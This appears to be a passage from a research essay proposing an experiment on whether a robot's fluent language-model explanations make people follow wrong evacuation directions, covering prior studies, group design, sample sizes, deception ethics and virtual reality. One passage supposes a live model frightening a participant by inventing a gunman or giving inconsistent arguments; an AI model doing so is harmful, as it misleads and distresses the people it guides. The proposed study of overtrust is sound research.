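Several studies come close to testing whether a robot's fluent explanations make people follow wrong guidance. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), a robotic guide dog led people past chairs and pedestrians while a language model described the route aloud, with remarks such as "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away. Continue forward." Participants rated the explanations after each walk. But the robot gave explanations in all three conditions, which differed only in what information the model received and how often it spoke. Because no group walked without explanations, the study can't show whether they changed where people went.

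The table compares the main studies on five features that the missing experiment needs. "Reason or none" means some participants got a reason and others did not.

| Study | Wrong advice | Reason or none | Language-model wording | Robot in the room | Danger or time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
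| Mishra and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Palod and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nayyar and colleagues, office simulation | No | Yes | No | No | Simulated |
| Nayyar and colleagues, real alarm | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robinette and colleagues | In one version | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holbrook and colleagues, virtual shooting | Yes | No | No | No | Simulated |
| González-Oliveras and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
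| Wang and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kim, Lee and Mutlu | Not planned | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pepper pilot on charities, lessons and meals | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robotic guide dog | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these studies has more than three of the five features. Eight of the ten possible pairs of features occur somewhere in the table, if simulated danger counts. The two missing pairs are a comparison of giving a reason with giving none when the robot is in the room, and danger, real or simulated, with advice worded by a language model.

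The first of these gaps would have been easy to fill. For example, González-Oliveras and colleagues could have had their robot tutor leave out its arguments for half of the students.

*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of research on language-model robots, claims that language models often make overtrust worse. The studies of language-model robots in the table were not designed to test this.

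### Eight groups

The missing experiment could start with a surprise smoke alarm that interrupts people as they read, as described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023). Participants would then reach a junction where a guide directs them away from the marked stairwell and towards the loading bay. Researchers would randomly assign them to eight groups, which would differ in whether the guide gives a reason, whether it is a robot or a loudspeaker, and whether its instruction is right or wrong.

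The easiest way to make an instruction right or wrong is to move the hazard and keep the words the same. The robot's sentence about smoke is true if the researchers put artificial smoke in the stairwell and false if they put it in the loading bay instead. Because the wording is identical, the false reason can't be better written than the true one.

However, if people see and hear exactly the same things whether the instructions are right or wrong, they can't follow right ones more often than wrong ones except by chance, so discrimination would be zero by design. People need some way to tell the difference, such as a small window in the stairwell door that shows either smoke or clear stairs to anyone who looks.

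The loudspeaker should stand where the robot stands and play the same recording at the same volume. It also needs a lit arrow, because the robot can point. The robot should not lead the way, since a loudspeaker can't. People are much more likely to follow a robot that leads than one that only points.

The main measure is whether people follow the instruction. The researchers should define this before they start, for example as crossing a line on the floor of the loading-bay corridor. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) shows the recorded paths of 60 people in a simulation. Some of those who left with the crowd had first moved towards the robot's exit, so it is worth recording both the direction people first take and the door they reach.

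Three other measures would help to explain the result:

- Error detection. Before revealing anything, the researchers ask whether the guide said anything untrue. They should also ask people who got a right instruction, because some people will report errors that don't exist.
- Delay. Cameras record how long people take to start moving and to choose a direction. In the office simulation, people who saw the shortest message, the bare request, took 36.6 seconds to get out, compared with 30.9 seconds for the placebic one. Nayyar and colleagues dismissed this as a fluke, so any claim about delay should come from a prediction made in advance.
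- Trust. A questionnaire comes last, and starts with an open question about why people went the way they did.

It also matters whether people looked through the window, because someone who sees that the stairs are clear and still follows the robot is making a different mistake from someone who never looks.

### Separating the parts of an explanation

If more people follow the robot when it says that smoke has filled the stairwell, the cause could be the sentence's content, its fluency, its length or how certain it sounds. Extra groups could separate these possible causes. Each message in the table begins with "Go to the loading bay".

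| Message | Added reason | Compare with | Difference tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | None | | |
| Placebic | "because that is the way to go" | Bare | Having the form of a reason |
| Fluent | "because thick smoke has filled the stairwell" | Placebic | Content |
| Clumsy | "because stairwell is by thick smoke filled" | Fluent | Fluency |
| Terse | "smoke on the stairs" | Fluent | Length |
| Hedged | "because thick smoke may have filled the stairwell" | Fluent | Confidence |

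The placebic, fluent and clumsy reasons all have seven words, so length can't explain a difference between them. The terse reason is a less clean test because it also leaves out that the smoke is thick.

Moving the smoke makes every message true for some people and false for others, so the experiment can separate the effect of a message's wording from the effect of its truth. Designers seem to face a choice between a terse true reason and a fluent false one, but if the experiment compared only those two and more people followed the fluent one, nobody would know whether they had responded to its wording or failed to notice that it was false.

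### Live or recorded speech

The robotic guide dog shows that a language model can talk while a robot moves, with a new request sent to the model every two or three seconds. People would also hear live speech outside the laboratory, and it lets them ask questions. If a visitor asks how the robot knows about the smoke, its answer might reveal that the robot is wrong or might convince her.

The Pepper pilot showed that researchers can't rely on a live model to give the same argument to every participant. The model might also give a reason to people in the group that should hear none, refuse to support a wrong direction, or badly frighten someone by inventing a gunman.

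Recorded output avoids these problems. Researchers could give a model the floor plan and the direction, ask it many times for a one-sentence reason, and have the robot play each participant one of the answers, chosen at random. Using 20 or 30 sentences would be much better than using only the most persuasive one, because the result would then apply to what the model typically says. Strictly speaking, though, a robot that plays recordings is scripted, even if a model wrote the script.

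Recorded speech is the better choice for the main experiment, because testing whether a reason changes what people do requires control over who hears one. A smaller experiment with live speech could follow. An operator would need to be able to cut the robot off, and the researchers would have to compare everyone assigned to a talking robot with everyone assigned to a silent one, whatever the model said.

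### How many people it would take

Let $p_1$ be the share of people who follow a wrong instruction without a reason, and $p_2$ the share who follow it with one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. Detecting a rise from 22% to 44%, as in the office simulation, takes about 68 people per group:

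$$\frac{7.84\times(0.1716+0.2464)}{0.22^2}\approx 68$$

Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. A rise from 50% to 60% requires about 380 people per group, and a rise from 50% to 55% requires about 1,560. The smaller rise is close to the average in the experiments with language-model explanations on screens.

Those figures are for the plain reading. The comparative reading combines the random errors of four groups. If about half of the people in each group follow, detecting an explanation effect that is 10 points larger for a robot than for a loudspeaker takes

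$$n = \frac{7.84\times 4\times 0.25}{0.10^2}\approx 780$$

people per group, or more than 3,100 in all. That is about four times the total needed to detect a 10-point effect with the robot alone. Adding the four groups that hear right instructions, at the same size, would double it again. If the robot added 20 points instead of 10, about 200 people per group would be enough.

Past samples were much smaller than this. Kim, Lee and Mutlu tested 32 people, González-Oliveras and colleagues tested 40, and the Penn State team tested 112 in its real building. Split into two equal groups, these samples could reliably detect only differences of about 44, 40 and 26 percentage points, assuming rates of following near 50%.

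Comparing the messages involves five tests, so it needs its own correction for false positives. Dividing the significance level by five raises the number of people needed per group from 68 to about 100, or about 600 for all six groups. A study of that size would detect only effects at least as large as the one in the office simulation, and the effect of fluency alone may well be smaller.

Time is also a problem. Wagner warns that once an experiment starts at a university, word that the emergency is fake may spread quickly, so he advises finishing within a few days and nights. A team that evacuated 20 people a day would need more than 150 days to test 3,100. To finish in time, it would have to work in many buildings at once or move part of the experiment into virtual reality.

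Asking each person to choose several times would reduce the number of people needed. Lu and colleagues got eight exit choices per person in their virtual metro station. Choices by the same person tend to be alike, so eight choices from one person provide less information than one choice from each of eight people. If the correlation between one person's choices were 0.3, an assumed but plausible figure, eight choices would provide as much information as single choices from about 2.6 people, and the number of people needed per group would fall from 780 to about 300. But only the first alarm can surprise participants, and a person who has already followed the robot into smoke is no longer a typical visitor.

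### Getting about half of people to follow

The experiment works best if about half of people follow the robot when it gives no reason. An exit sign probably won't lower the rate that far. Paul Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 participants in the 2016 experiment left through the marked exit.

Other people can have a stronger influence, perhaps too strong for this experiment. Wagner reports that in the simulation with silent robots, 27% of people followed robots that stood still and pointed, but only 2% did when a crowd ran the other way. With so few people following the robot, any increase from having it give a reason might be too small to measure.

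Nayyar and Wagner planned to test what happens when confederates, people secretly working for the researchers, ignore the robot. The missing experiment could use one or two confederates who walk calmly towards the stairs. A pilot study in which the robot gives no reasons would show whether to add or remove a confederate.

The confederates contradict the robot's direction, and the window in the stairwell door lets participants see that its reason is false. The window has to be fairly inconspicuous, so that participants must take a few steps towards the door to look through it. The experiment can then also show whether the robot's reason stops them from checking. If everyone could see clear stairs from the junction, it would mostly show that people reject claims they can see are false.

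Having the robot make a mistake beforehand is a less dependable way to lower the rate. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that earlier mistakes discouraged people from following the robot in simulations but not in the smoke-filled building.

### Deception, fear and consent

The experiment would deceive people about the alarm and, in half of the groups, about the way out. It would also have to frighten them a little. Wagner points out that people who believe a staged emergency is real might panic and hurt themselves, but if they don't believe it, researchers learn little about how people behave in a real one. An ethics board would have to approve the compromise between safety and realism.

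Both routes must be physically safe, whatever participants are told. The artificial smoke should stay behind a second door, with a staff member there to stop people before they reach the smoke. People with heart or breathing problems should not take part.

If the alarm is to be a surprise, participants can give only partial consent. Before their virtual shooting, Holbrook and colleagues told participants that a program would choose events that could happen on a university campus, from classes to life-threatening emergencies. This let people refuse without learning what would happen or when. The drawback is that some participants will be expecting an emergency. The robot also reminded people that they could use any visible exit, to discourage them from following it merely because they thought the experiment required it. The experiment in the office building needs a similar reminder.

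Money can replace some of the fear. Shipman, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, promised people up to £40 but only £5 if they failed, without telling them what counted as failing. After five minutes of unrelated tasks, an actor came in and shouted that anyone the actor touched would lose the money. In an evacuation experiment, a bonus for getting out quickly could add pressure without thicker smoke. Holbrook and colleagues were instead adding suits that use electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt. Such suits would be hard to justify here before anyone had tried an alarm and a bonus.

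Debriefing matters more than usual because participants may keep believing a false reason after the experiment ends. Someone who still believes that the stairwell is unsafe, or that alarms in that building are fake, could make a bad choice in a real fire. The researchers should tell participants straight away which claims were false and show them the real exits. They should also explain that many people follow the robot, so that participants don't feel foolish.

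Wagner argues that evacuation robots that lie to get people to comply would probably be unethical in general, and that nobody should deploy one without a reasonable guarantee that it will do no harm. The second point is an argument for running the experiment, because it is hard to give such a guarantee for a talking robot without knowing what people do when it is wrong.

### Whether virtual reality can replace a real building

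In virtual reality, people can walk towards a fire without risking burns or a fall on the stairs. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* is the most relevant test of whether they behave realistically there. It reports a preregistered virtual replication of an earlier robot-guided evacuation in a real building. Exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched those in the original evacuation.

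This is encouraging, but the original appears to be the Penn State experiment, where about 95% of people followed. If nearly everyone follows in both settings, their choices will match even if they respond to reasons differently. Matching results with silent robots therefore don't establish that virtual reality would measure the effect of explanations accurately. To check that, researchers would have to at least compare robots that give a reason with robots that don't, in both settings.

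Other comparisons also mostly support the use of virtual reality. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, 150 people each heard one fire alarm in matched physical and virtual settings, and Shipman and colleagues describe the results from the two settings as agreeing. Shipman and colleagues also staged a knife attack themselves, with 80 people in a real sports hall and 55 virtual trials. People reported almost identical psychological responses and moved in similar ways in both settings, although men and women differed.

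The simulation equipment may matter, however. Shipman and colleagues cite a study in which people wearing a headset made similar exit choices to people in a real building, while a room with images projected on its walls produced very different results. An older study simulated smoke in a hotel on an ordinary screen, and people's choices matched reality in some scenarios but not in others. Wagner writes that his laboratory had mixed success confirming simulation results with physical experiments.

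People can also report equal trust for different reasons. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people guard computer servers with patrol robots, half on a real campus and half in an on-screen copy of it. Trust did not differ significantly, though with 14 people per group only a large difference would have shown up. In interviews, people on the real campus said they trusted the robots partly because the robots were physically there, but they often wanted to see an intruder for themselves. People who used the on-screen copy talked about how reliable the alerts had been. If people check more in real buildings, virtual experiments will overestimate how many follow a robot that gives a false reason.

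Virtual reality experiments also can't show whether a robot's physical presence matters, because a robot seen in a headset isn't in the room. Comparing a virtual robot with a virtual loudspeaker would test only the effect of appearing to have a body.

It would be sensible to compare the messages and adjust the confederates in virtual reality first, then test the bare instruction and the most persuasive reason in a real building. Wagner makes the same general recommendation, to run large simulations first and then a few realistic experiments on whatever looks most promising. The experiment in the real building could test the plain reading with a few hundred people, but a proper test of the comparative reading would probably need several laboratories.

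### What each result would mean

If a clearly larger share of people follow wrong instructions when the robot gives a reason than when it gives none, that would confirm the worry on the plain reading. To confirm the comparative reading, the increase would also have to be clearly larger with the robot than with the loudspeaker.

Refuting the worry is harder, because a difference that isn't statistically significant could still be large enough to matter. Before they start, the researchers should decide on the smallest effect they would care about. If that is 5 percentage points, the confidence interval has to exclude a rise of 5 points or more. Even if exactly the same share of people followed the robot with and without a reason, this would take about 770 people per group. The result would also mean little if people hadn't believed the alarm or hadn't heard the reason, so the researchers should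 ask them about both.

Explanations would have helped if fewer people followed wrong instructions and no fewer followed right ones. This could happen if the mention of smoke led people to look through the window. The error reports would also show more people noticing false claims and no more people doubting true ones.

Judging by the screen experiments, the most likely result may be that people follow both right and wrong instructions more often when the robot gives reasons. Designers would then have to weigh the benefit against the harm.

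Comparing the messages would show what to fix. If the clumsy and terse reasons led as many people to follow the robot as the fluent one did, fluent wording would not be the problem, and a robot playing a fixed recording about smoke would be just as dangerous when wrong. If the fluent reason alone made people more likely to follow the robot, designers could reduce the danger by making it speak more plainly.
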